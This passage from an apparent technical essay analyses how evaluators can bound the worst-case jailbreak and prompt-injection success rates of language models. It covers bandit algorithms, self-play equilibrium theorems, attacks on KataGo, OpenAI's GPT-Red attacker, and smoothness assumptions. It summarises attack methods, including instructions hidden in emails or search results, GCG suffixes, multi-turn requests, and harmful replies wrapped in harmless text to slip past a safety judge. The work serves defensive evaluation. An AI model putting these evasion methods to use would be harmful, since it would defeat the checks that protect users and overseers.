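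### Bounds for a single run

EXP3's bound of 0.26 applies to expected regret, which is an average over the algorithm's random choices, but an evaluator usually runs the test only once. An expected regret of 0.26 could mean a regret of 0 in 74 per cent of runs and 1 in the other 26 per cent. In a run with a regret of 1, the tester never succeeds, even though some attack on the list would have worked every time.

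A certificate for one run needs a high-probability bound, which limits how often a run with large regret can occur. EXP3 has no useful bound of this kind because the variance of an attack's estimated failures grows without limit as its probability of selection falls towards zero. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore use a variant called EXP3.P, which adds a bonus to every attack's estimated success and makes some of its choices uniformly at random. With probability 1 − δ, its average regret is at most 5.15√(*K* ln(*K*/δ)/*T*). At 95 per cent confidence, this bound is 1.22 for the sizes above, which is uninformative because no success rate exceeds 1.

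*Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) obtains a better bound by recording 1/(*p* + γ) failures instead of 1/*p*, where γ is a small constant that limits how large an estimate can get. This algorithm, EXP3-IX, needs no uniformly random choices. Its bound is 0.67 if the tester sets it up for 95 per cent confidence, and 0.74 with settings that work for every confidence level at once.

A tester who runs EXP3-IX can also bound each attack's success rate without a regret certificate. Neu proves that, with probability 1 − δ, no attack's estimated failures exceed its true failures by more than ln(*K*/δ)/(2γ). Subtracting this amount from an attack's estimated failures gives a lower bound on its true failures, and so an upper bound on its successes. With the γ from Neu's general settings, the correction adds 0.22 to the success rate, which is much better than 0.67, though γ also loosens the bound by making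 the failure estimates somewhat too low.

### Testing every attack equally

An evaluator can instead test each attack equally often, using 9,030 calls to run each of the 70 attacks on 129 randomly chosen requests. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound again give the margin. After *n* tests of each of *M* attacks, the chance that any true rate exceeds its observed rate by ε or more is at most *M* exp(−2*n*ε²), in the notation of the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). For *M* = 70 and *n* = 129, this bound is 5 per cent at ε = 0.17.

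That margin covers all 70 rates at once, but a worst-case claim only requires that the strongest attack's observed rate is not far below its true rate. The evaluator doesn't need to know which attack is strongest, because the highest observed rate on the list is at least as high as that attack's. Since only one estimate has to hold, the factor *M* disappears and the margin falls to 0.11.

| Method | Calls to the model | Added to the observed rate | When the bound holds |
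|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 632,520 | 0.015 | Every run |
| EXP3 | 9,036 | 0.26 | On average over runs |
| EXP3.P | 9,036 | 1.22 | 95% of runs |
| EXP3-IX | 9,036 | 0.67 | 95% of runs |
| Equal testing, all 70 attacks at once | 9,030 | 0.17 | 95% of runs |
| Equal testing, strongest attack only | 9,030 | 0.11 | 95% of runs |

Equal testing gives an even tighter bound if no attack succeeds. An attack that succeeds on more than 2.3 per cent of requests has less than a 5 per cent chance of failing on all 129, so a clean test certifies a bound of 2.3 per cent. EXP3's bound can't drop below 0.26 in a test of this length, even if every attack fails. The same reasoning reduces the number of trials needed by the evaluator with 1,000 attacks, who can certify 5 per cent with 59 clean trials of each attack instead of 194.

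When some attacks work, the gap between regret bounds and equal testing is smaller than the table suggests. A regret bound is added to the tester's average success rate, which is lowered by rounds spent on weak attacks, while the equal-testing margin is added to the highest observed rate. Suppose the best attack works 40 per cent of the time and an EXP3 tester averages 30 per cent. EXP3's bound then gives 56 per cent and equal testing gives about 51. For a single run at 95 per cent confidence, EXP3-IX would give 97 per cent.

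Equal testing takes about 42,000 calls to reduce the margin to 0.05. EXP3 needs 238,000 for a bound in expectation, and EXP3-IX needs 1.6 million for a bound that holds in 95 per cent of runs.

### Why low regret is the wrong target

Regret minimisers do badly here because they solve a different problem. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a medical trial on severely ill patients, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so the doctors want to keep regret low during the trial. A company testing face creams before a launch cares only about the cream it finally picks. An evaluator is in the company's position, because a failed attack takes no more resources to run than a successful one.

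Bubeck and colleagues call the shortfall of the final pick its simple regret, and prove that the smaller the guaranteed bound on regret during testing, the larger the simple regret must be at the end. A good regret minimiser such as UCB1 rarely returns to weak-looking attacks, so its simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of *T*, whereas testing every attack equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. These rates apply to long tests. Bubeck and colleagues also show that regret minimisers can make a better final pick than equal testing when the number of tests is small or moderate.

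A low simple regret wouldn't be a certificate either. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls simple regret "unverifiable" because an algorithm can pick a nearly optimal option without being able to show that it has.

One advantage of regret bounds is that EXP3's holds for any sequence of requests. Shukla and colleagues use this to argue against equal testing. For one Llama model, they ordered the requests so that the first 129 favoured a poor attack. A tester who ran all 70 attacks on those 129 requests and kept the winner succeeded on only 5.1 per cent of the final test requests, against 67.2 per cent for Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm. But an evaluator controls the order of the requests, and the equal-testing margin holds once they are shuffled. The comparison also doesn't rest on a worst-case theorem, since the guarantees that the paper cites for Thompson sampling assume that each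 attack has a fixed success rate.

The advantage matters more if the defender changes during the test, for example when the developer updates a filter every night. EXP3's bound still applies, but it is harder to interpret if the filter reacts to the tester's own attacks. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out, regret compares the tester with a fixed choice facing the same sequence of responses, and a reactive opponent would have responded differently to that choice. For example, a filter that learns to block the most frequent attacks might have blocked the "best fixed attack" within a day.

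### Bandit algorithms as attackers

Shukla and colleagues wanted to know whether a non-expert could pick an effective attack from the many public ones. They weren't trying to certify anything. They assembled 11,279 harmful requests, mostly from seven existing benchmarks, and tested 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to 120 billion parameters. A language model judged each reply. The algorithms learned on the 9,036 training requests, and the main results come from 1,239 separate test requests that people had checked.

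Without any attack, the models complied with 44 per cent of the test requests on average. The attack with the highest average across models raised this to 73 per cent. But the most effective attack varied between models. On one model, Thompson sampling reached 49 per cent, while the attack with the highest average reached only 6 per cent. When the researchers removed the 60 attacks with the highest averages, several algorithms still succeeded about half the time with the remaining ten, compared with about 20 per cent for random selection. An evaluator therefore can't safely shorten the list by dropping attacks that did poorly on other models.

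Consistent with the theory, average regret fell as the algorithms saw more requests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the regret of both Thompson sampling and a full-information relative of Hedge came close to zero. EXP3, in its original version with some uniformly random choices, also improved with more training. These results are much better than the worst-case bounds guarantee, but an evaluator with bandit feedback could not have known that. To calculate regret, Shukla and colleagues needed the result of every attack on every request, about 12 million replies across the 15 models.

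They also froze each algorithm's final preferences after training and applied them to the test requests. In most cases, regret on the test requests also fell with longer training. This is encouraging, but the regret theorems don't guarantee it because they cover only the learning phase.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to styles of attack in *Red-Bandit*. They trained ten versions of an attacker model, each to write prompts in one style, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them based on how the target responded. The paper defines regret but gives no bound on it for the experiments. One of its two selection rules is UCB1, which has a proven regret bound if each style has a fixed success rate. The other keeps picking a random style in a tenth of all rounds, so its average regret can't shrink to zero unless all ten styles work equally well.

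On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned selection succeeded on the first try for 58.7 per cent of requests, compared with 55.8 per cent for random selection among the same ten styles. With about 104 test requests, the difference is three requests. EXP3's bound on average regret would be 0.67 over 104 rounds with ten options, so a test this short could certify very little even with a suitable algorithm.

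Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles the algorithm settles on can help diagnose a model's weaknesses, but there is reason for caution in their own data. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the rule with random picks spent 71 per cent of its attempts on a style that UCB1 used 10 per cent of the time. Several styles may have worked about equally well, or at least one rule may not yet have found the best one.

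### Attackers who choose for each request

A regret certificate covers only the comparator set, the list of fixed attacks against which the theorem measures regret. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a different attack for each request. Suppose exactly one of the 70 attacks works on each request, with no pattern to which one. Each fixed attack then succeeds about 1.4 per cent of the time, and a long enough test would correctly certify a rate close to that. An attacker who knew which attack worked on each request would succeed every time.

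Dynamic regret measures the tester's shortfall against this stronger attacker. It replaces the best fixed attack with the best attack in each round:

Σₜ [maxᵢ *g*ᵢ,ₜ − *g*ₜ],

where *g*ᵢ,ₜ is 1 if attack *i* would have worked in round *t* and 0 if not, and *g*ₜ is the tester's own result. In the example, no tester can do better than guess, so the average dynamic regret is 69/70, or 0.986, however long the test lasts. For this reason no algorithm can guarantee that average dynamic regret shrinks to zero against every sequence.

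Shukla and colleagues report that learned selection outperformed the best individual attacks. This isn't necessarily evidence of this kind, because those attacks were the best on average across all 15 models, not the best on each model. Three of the six algorithms, including EXP3 and Thompson sampling, choose an attack without using the request. Once frozen, they choose each attack with a fixed probability, so their expected success rate is a weighted average of the individual attacks' success rates and can't exceed the highest of them.

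The experiment with repeated attempts is better evidence. When an attacker could try five different attacks on each request, average success reached 97 per cent. For some algorithms, success was up to 36 percentage points higher than with one attempt. The models always gave the same reply to the same input, so any gain had to come from switching attacks. Part of the gain may reflect poor first choices, but it suggests that different attacks work on different requests.

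Regret theory can cover some of these attackers by enlarging the comparator set, but the bounds become much looser. An attacker might choose a separate attack for each of the benchmark's six subject areas, which allows 70⁶ rules, or about 118 billion. The best bound that Neu cites for this setting is √(2*K* ln *N*/*T*) in expectation, where *N* is the number of rules. This comes to 0.63. Neu also bounds regret against an attacker who may switch attacks a limited number of times during the test. At 95 per cent confidence, that bound is already 1.01 with one switch allowed.

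Equal testing can easily bound the strongest of these attackers if the evaluator runs all 70 attacks on the same 129 requests. The evaluator takes the share of requests on which at least one attack worked and adds a margin of 0.11. With 95 per cent confidence, the total is an upper limit on the success rate of any attacker who picks one attack from the list for each new request of the same kind, however well they choose. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, the limit also covers an attacker who tries all 70. In the example where one attack works on each request, all 129 requests would count as failures, and the evaluator would report 100 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

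## Whether self-play training supplies the guarantee

All the bounds so far come from testing a finished model. A developer might hope to get a bound from training instead, by training the model against an attacker that is also learning. If this self-play reaches an equilibrium, the attacker has no better attack to switch to, so nobody needs to test the attacks it hasn't tried. Two research teams have proved theorems of this kind for language models.

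### The equilibrium theorems

Liu and colleagues train a single model to play both attacker and defender. In their Theorem 1, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker tries to minimise it. They prove by contradiction that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe.

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker who always sends that prompt holds the defender's reward to −1.
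2. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as this one, so the defender's reward at equilibrium is also −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything would get at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

The argument requires that training reaches an exact equilibrium, that the attacker can send any prompt, that the reward identifies every harmful reply, and that a refusal counts as safe. A developer can easily meet the last condition, but the others are harder.

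In practice, the attacker can only rewrite requests from a set of 26,000, and it loses reward if its rewrite makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful. An appendix treats rules like this as limits on the attacker's strategies, so the theorem covers only attackers that follow them.

The reward comes from WildGuard, the automated judge that missed every harmful reply in Eiras and colleagues' test when the harmful content was surrounded by harmless text. A defender that learned to hide harmful answers this way would earn a perfect score. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with a different judge, it did even better on 8 of 11 measures, so the average gains don't seem to come from exploiting WildGuard's errors. But a worst-case claim must also cover replies that both judges miss.

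The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, although most deployed models answer partly at random. When the defender's replies vary, the same steps show only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. *MAGIC* points out that good replies can offset unsafe ones in that average.

Suppose there are only two prompts. One asks openly for bomb-making instructions, and the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The other disguises the request, and a helpful, harmless answer to it scores 1 while a harmful one scores −1. The defender always refuses the open request, but it answers the disguised one harmfully half the time and harmlessly otherwise. The attacker always sends the open request. The attacker can't gain by switching, because both prompts give the defender an average reward of 0. The defender can't gain by changing its replies either, because it already gives the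 best reply to the open request and never sees the disguised one. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender's worst-case failure rate is 50 per cent.

*MAGIC* rules out this case by using a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, which also covers prompts that the attacker never sends. Its theorem assumes that every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0, and that unsafe replies have negative rewards. In this equilibrium, the defender gives only the replies with the highest reward for each prompt, because any other reply would lower its average. That highest reward is at least 0, so every reply the defender might give is safe.

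This conclusion is stronger, but it follows mostly from the definition. A defender that always gives the best possible reply will be safe wherever a safe reply exists, but such a defender is hard to produce. *MAGIC* describes computing the exact equilibrium as "generally intractable" for large language models. Under ordinary sampling, a language model also gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, so it can only approximate such a defender.

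### Coming close to equilibrium

Let ε be the sum of what the attacker and the defender could each still gain by switching strategy. By the same reasoning that linked regret to equilibrium, the worst-case failure rate is at most the value of the game plus ε. If only harmful replies count as failures and the defender may refuse, the value of the game is 0, so an ε of 0.05 would guarantee a worst-case failure rate of at most 5 per cent.

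The guarantee is weaker if helpful replies receive extra reward, as they do in Liu and colleagues' theorem. If a safe reply can score up to *s*, the failure rate on a prompt can be as high as (*s* + ε)/(1 + *s*). With ε = 0.1, this limit is 10 per cent for *s* = 0 and 55 per cent for *s* = 1.

Neither paper measures ε. Training logs record only how often the current attacker succeeds. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the best attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time, ε is at least 0.79. To measure ε, the developer would have to find the best attack, which is the problem the equilibrium was supposed to solve.

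*MAGIC*'s version requires even more, because the defender has to be close to its best reply on every prompt separately, whereas training improves its average over the prompts the attacker sends. In *MAGIC*'s training reward, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing a harmful request and loses 1.5 for complying. An average shortfall of 0.003 could therefore mean that the defender always complies with one request in a thousand. The average also doesn't limit what the defender does with prompts the attacker doesn't send.

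### Why a flat training curve doesn't measure the gap

Steady success rates on both sides don't show that ε is small, because the rates also level off when the attacker is stuck. If two players of rock-paper-scissors both always play rock, every game is a draw until one of them tries paper. The training schedule can also flatten the curve. Liu and colleagues reduce the size of the learning steps during training, to about a third of the original size by the end.

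*ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier techniques for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge rather than settle. The regret theorems avoid this problem by averaging over all the strategies played, but developers deploy only the final version of a model.

In Liu and colleagues' self-play training, the defender's share of harmless replies levels off near 100 per cent. It also reaches that level quickly in a comparison run where the attacks are fixed and only the defender learns. Yet on a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on fixed attacks failed 51 per cent of the time, while the same model trained by self-play failed 27 per cent of the time.

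*MAGIC* reports that its game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. Its evidence is a set of matches on 320 harmful requests between attackers and defenders from different stages of the same training run. Attackers from outside the run did much better. The table gives attack success rates on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after each kind of training. The two papers used different test conditions, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.

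| Attack | Liu and colleagues, before | After | *MAGIC*, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | – | – | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 88.0% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 85.4% |

Both methods made the model safer against every attack tested. But PAIR and AutoDAN each send a single prompt, and a model close to *MAGIC*'s equilibrium would almost never fail against them. *MAGIC*'s model even complied with 13 per cent of undisguised harmful requests.

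### Training a new attacker against a frozen defender

The standard way to test a claimed equilibrium is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues did with simulated robots. Game theorists call this attacker an approximate best response. Its success rate in fresh games gives a lower bound on the defender's worst-case failure rate.

In Timbers and colleagues' version, the attacker searches through possible continuations of the game. It uses the defender's strategy to predict the defender's moves and a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network then learns from the results. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, this method found between 86 and 99.6 per cent of the exact exploitability.

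Their experiments also show why a good record against strong opponents is not enough to bound a program's worst-case loss. A program that had trained on 100,000 games of Leduc lost only 0.72 points a game to a near-optimal opponent. A best response would have won about 2.4 points a game from it, slightly more than from a player that moves at random.

### KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to expect that such a strong program would be hard to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this by training attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

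The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched this weakness and repeated the attack.

The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and letting it be captured. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of games. An optimal player that held each colour in half the games would lose no more than half of them, so if KataGo's games were split this way, a loss rate of 97 per cent implies an exploitability of at least 0.47.

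The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against copies of itself, but self-play gave those copies no incentive to try such a strange strategy. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-play tends to remove only the weaknesses that are easy to find.

Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to fix the problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was to add positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training, as its developer had already begun to do. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But further training, using only 8 per cent as much compute as the defence, produced a slightly changed version of that attacker that won 92 per cent of games.

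The second defence closely resembles the self-play training of language models. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 42 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched fewer positions per move. Its training used less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute.

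Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the version of KataGo they had trained to beat. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could easily have believed the game had reached equilibrium. But the ninth attacker beat those versions too, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck.

The defence did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the separate attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent. The third defence, a different neural-network design, lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained attacker.

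KataGo's failures don't prove that every form of self-play will fall short. Tseng and colleagues point out that methods that maintain a varied population of strategies, or that minimise regret, may be more robust. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search that needs no training and uses less compute, but it too can only provide a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

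### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since run self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that specialises in prompt injection. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to override those of its developer or user, for example by hiding them in an email the model will read.

In a typical training game, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the defender leak a password, and may alter one search result or a few files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack obeys the rules and succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

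In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often explored too little and settled on a narrow class of attacks, so GPT-Red's designers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one method and rose again as the attacker found another. A developer who stopped during one of these dips would have recorded a reassuringly low success rate, even though the attacker would soon have found another method if training had continued.

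GPT-Red's successes give strong lower bounds on a model's vulnerability. One test replicated a 2025 public competition with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found working attacks in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13 per cent. An evaluator who had only the human results would have missed most of the weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues add that people might still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try, so the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be higher than 84 per cent.

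GPT-Red also found attacks that worked on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Outside these test environments, it got a live AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted them far better than its predecessors had.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
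| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the replica of the 2025 competition | Below 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| Strong attacks and scenarios kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

The rates vary too widely for the lowest to represent the model's safety in general, although some recorded failures may be scoring errors and the tests of GPT-Red in the competition replica left out protections that OpenAI puts around the model. The 0.05 per cent is also an average over attempts, so a particular attack could still work every time.

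GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 show that a capable attacker with a given number of attempts now finds these attacks much harder to produce. They do not give an upper bound on GPT-5.6's worst-case failure rate, because no theorem limits GPT-Red's regret. An equilibrium argument could not supply that bound either. GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so any equilibrium it reached would have been with other defenders.

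GPT-Red can adapt to GPT-5.6 during a test by trying out drafts, but it learned its methods against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, attackers often did much better after researchers retrained them against the improved defender, and GPT-Red could also do much better if it were retrained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that take several turns, and jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content, so a low success rate in those areas may simply reflect its limited training.

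## When tested attacks can speak for untested ones

An evaluator can bound the success rate of an untested attack only by assuming that it is related in some way to tested ones. The standard assumptions in bandit theory are smoothness, linear structure and Gaussian processes. Under each, the number of trials needed for a certificate depends on a measure of how much the attacks differ instead of on the number of attacks, which can be far larger.

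### Smoothness

Similar attacks may have similar success rates. Let *f*(*x*) be the success rate of attack *x*, and suppose there is some way to measure the distance between two attacks. The function *f* is Lipschitz with constant *L* if, for every pair of attacks,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *y*).

An evaluator who knows *L* can divide the attack space into small cells, test one attack in the middle of each, and add *L* times the cell's radius to the result to allow for the cell's untested attacks. The number of tests needed then depends on the covering number *N*(*r*), which *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008) defines as the smallest number of sets of diameter *r* needed to cover the space. If *N*(*r*) grows like 1/*r*ᵈ as *r* shrinks, the space has covering dimension *d*.

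For example, suppose each attack is described by *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and *L* = 1. The distance between two attacks is the largest difference in any of these numbers. This is a very smooth model, because the success rate can rise from 0 to 1 only across the full width of the space. To certify that no attack works more than 5 per cent of the time, the evaluator can allow 2.5 percentage points for distance and 2.5 for sampling error. Dividing the space into cells of width 0.05 and testing the attack at the centre of each puts every attack within 0.025 of a tested one, and requires 20ᵈ cells. If some attack worked more than 5 per cent of the time, the tested attack in its cell would work more than 2.5 per cent of the time, and would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing all 119 trials.

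| Dimensions | Attacks to test | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,380 |
| 2 | 400 | 47,600 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 952,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 381 million |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1.2 quadrillion |

Allowing more for distance and less for sampling error reduces the ten-dimensional total to about 17 trillion, which is still impractical. Doubling *L* multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ, or 1,024 in ten dimensions. Embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although the attacks that matter may vary in fewer.

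Choosing the tests more cleverly helps least when the model is safe. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study how many exact, noise-free evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function and prove that it is within ε of the true one. The number is nearly proportional to the integral, over the whole space, of

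1/(*f*\* − *f*(*x*) + ε)ᵈ,

where *f*\* is the maximum. Regions far below the maximum add little, so a model with one strong attack and many weak ones is relatively cheap to certify. A constant function is the worst case. Any point is then a maximum, so the first guess is correct, but proving it takes about (*L*/ε)ᵈ evaluations because a bump could hide between widely spaced points. A model that refuses everything presents the evaluator with exactly this flat function.

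Regret bounds can obscure how many tests a certificate needs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm whose regret depends on the "zooming dimension", which measures how many cells it takes to cover the attacks that fall short of the best one by a given amount. If every attack fails equally often, none falls short, and the zooming dimension is zero. The tester then has no regret but must still test the full grid to issue the certificate.

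### Linear models and Gaussian processes

Suppose each attack can include any of 20 ingredients, such as a role-play frame or a claimed profession, and each ingredient adds a fixed amount to the success rate regardless of which others are present. These 20 amounts and a baseline determine the success rates of all one million or so combinations, so this is a linear model with *d* = 21 features.

The evaluator runs *n* trials on a balanced set of combinations, in which each ingredient appears half the time and no two tend to appear together, and fits the amounts by least squares. With probability 1 − δ, the estimate for the strongest combination is too low by at most

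√(*d* ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)).

This is the margin for *d* unrelated attacks tested *n*/*d* times each. A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes about 12,600 trials for a million combinations, compared with 42,000 for the earlier list of 70 unrelated attacks. Regret improves similarly. Standard algorithms for linear problems have regret of order *d*√*T*, ignoring logarithms, whereas regret for a list of *K* unrelated attacks grows like √(*KT*).

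The effects of ingredients in real attacks are unlikely to simply add up. A role-play frame and a claimed profession might each fail alone but work together. Giving every pair of ingredients its own effect raises the number of features to 211 and the number of trials to about 126,000. Adding triples raises them to 1,351 and about 809,000. With every possible interaction included, there are as many features as combinations, so the model no longer saves any trials. A combination lock is the extreme case, because nothing happens until every ingredient is right.

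A small error in the linear model can also make the bound much too low. If the true success rates differ from the model's by up to μ, the bound can be too low by as much as μ(1 + √*d*) on top of the sampling margin, where *d* is the number of features. With 21 features, a misfit of one percentage point can add 5.6 percentage points to the error.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that treats success rates as random quantities, correlated between similar attacks. A formula called the kernel sets how fast the correlation fades with the distance between attacks. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one "length scale" and 0.01 at three. After some tests, the model gives each untested attack an estimated success rate *m*(*x*) and a standard deviation *s*(*x*). The evaluator then uses *m*(*x*) plus a multiple of *s*(*x*) as the upper bound.

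The number of tests needed depends on the maximum information gain γ, the most that *T* tests could reveal about the whole function. In the usual analysis, average regret is of order √(γ/*T*), apart from a factor for the confidence level. For the squared-exponential kernel in *d* dimensions, γ grows like (ln *T*)^(*d*+1). Ignoring constants, a million tests give an average regret of about 0.05 in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions the formula gives a number far above 1, which is useless.

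With a fixed kernel, *s*(*x*) depends on where the evaluator tested and not on the results. After a clean test, it is therefore the same whether or not a working attack lies between the tested points. Confidence based on *s*(*x*) is justified only if the kernel is right.

### How failure rates change between similar attacks

Recent experiments offer some evidence on whether language models are smooth in this sense. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested the same 100 fluent jailbreak prompts on six open-weight models, with and without defences that alter the prompt. One defence has a model reword each prompt seven times and follows the majority outcome. With it, the attacks' success rate rose from 24 to 32 per cent on Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56 to 62.5 per cent on IBM's Granite, changes small enough to be sampling noise. The rewordings of a given prompt also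 tended to succeed or fail together. This is some evidence of smoothness under paraphrase, but a worst-case bound has to cover every rewording, and a majority vote can hide one that behaves differently from the rest.

Random typing errors had a less predictable effect. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, randomly changes some characters in several copies of a prompt and also takes a majority vote. With 10 per cent of characters changed, it raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 per cent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the errors leave the meaning intact but disrupt the wording that the model has learnt to refuse.

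Attacks that a computer has optimised are much more fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed random characters in nonsense suffixes that an algorithm called GCG had designed to jailbreak the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fitted the success rate after *k* changes as 0.292 exp(−0.376*k*) + 0.013. By this formula, changing two characters cuts the rate from about 30 to 15 per cent, and changing just one cuts it by 9 percentage points. If distance means the number of changed characters, *L* must therefore be at least 0.09. Even if one string never succeeded in testing, its nearest neighbours could still succeed 9 per cent of the time, so an evaluator certifying a maximum of 5 per cent would have to test every string.

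Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found an even larger effect. Their attack searches for a suffix token by token, but a change as small as an extra space can make the model split the same text into different tokens. When the search ignored this, the attack's success rate on a defended Llama 3 model fell from 88 to 9 per cent. An evaluator who tested this near-copy of the attack would probably see it fail, although the original works.

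Different kinds of attack can have very different success rates. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 of Pratap and colleagues' single prompts but failed in 75.7 per cent of conversations that spread a harmful request over four turns, even with a monitor designed to detect this. A smoothness assumption that covers both kinds of attack would have to place them very far apart, so tests of one kind would not bound the failure rate on the other.

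Evaluators might also hope to apply one model's results to another. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, took 15 prompts that had caused errors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter one. In a preliminary manual review, a substantial fraction also caused errors in the larger model. This suggests that related models share weaknesses, though the sample is tiny and the paper gives no rate. But in Pratap and colleagues' tests, the prompts that succeeded 56 per cent of the time on Granite never succeeded on four of the other models.

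An attack's failure to transfer is no evidence of safety either. Chen and colleagues put a filter that blocks improbable-looking text in front of Llama 3. Suffixes optimised against the unfiltered model succeeded against the filtered system only 8 per cent of the time, but optimising against the whole system for the same number of steps raised the success rate to 88 per cent.

### Why a sample cannot supply the constant

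The natural way to estimate *L* is to run many pairs of similar attacks and take the largest change in success rate per unit of distance. This gives a lower bound on *L*, just as the best attack found gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, but the certificate needs an upper bound. If no tested attack succeeds, every observed rate is zero, so the estimate of *L* is also zero. Using that estimate in the certificate would certify the whole attack space from a single attack.

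More tests do not solve the problem. If the tested points are 0.1 apart on a line, a model with *L* = 20 can have a success rate of zero at every tested point and an attack halfway between two of them that works every time. The needle argument also applies, since the evaluator cannot use these tests to distinguish this model from a safe one. Bachoc and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows an upper limit on *L* in advance, and say their lower bound suggests that no certified algorithm could adapt to an unknown *L*.

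SmoothLLM's original certificate has a similar weakness. It assumes that an attack always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the success rate falls gradually and does not reach zero, so they assume that it is at most ε after *k* changes. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives *k* = 6 for ε = 0.05. Their assumption describes the attacks better, but both *k* and ε come from attacks they tested. They note that PAIR, a different attack method, would need a larger *k*.

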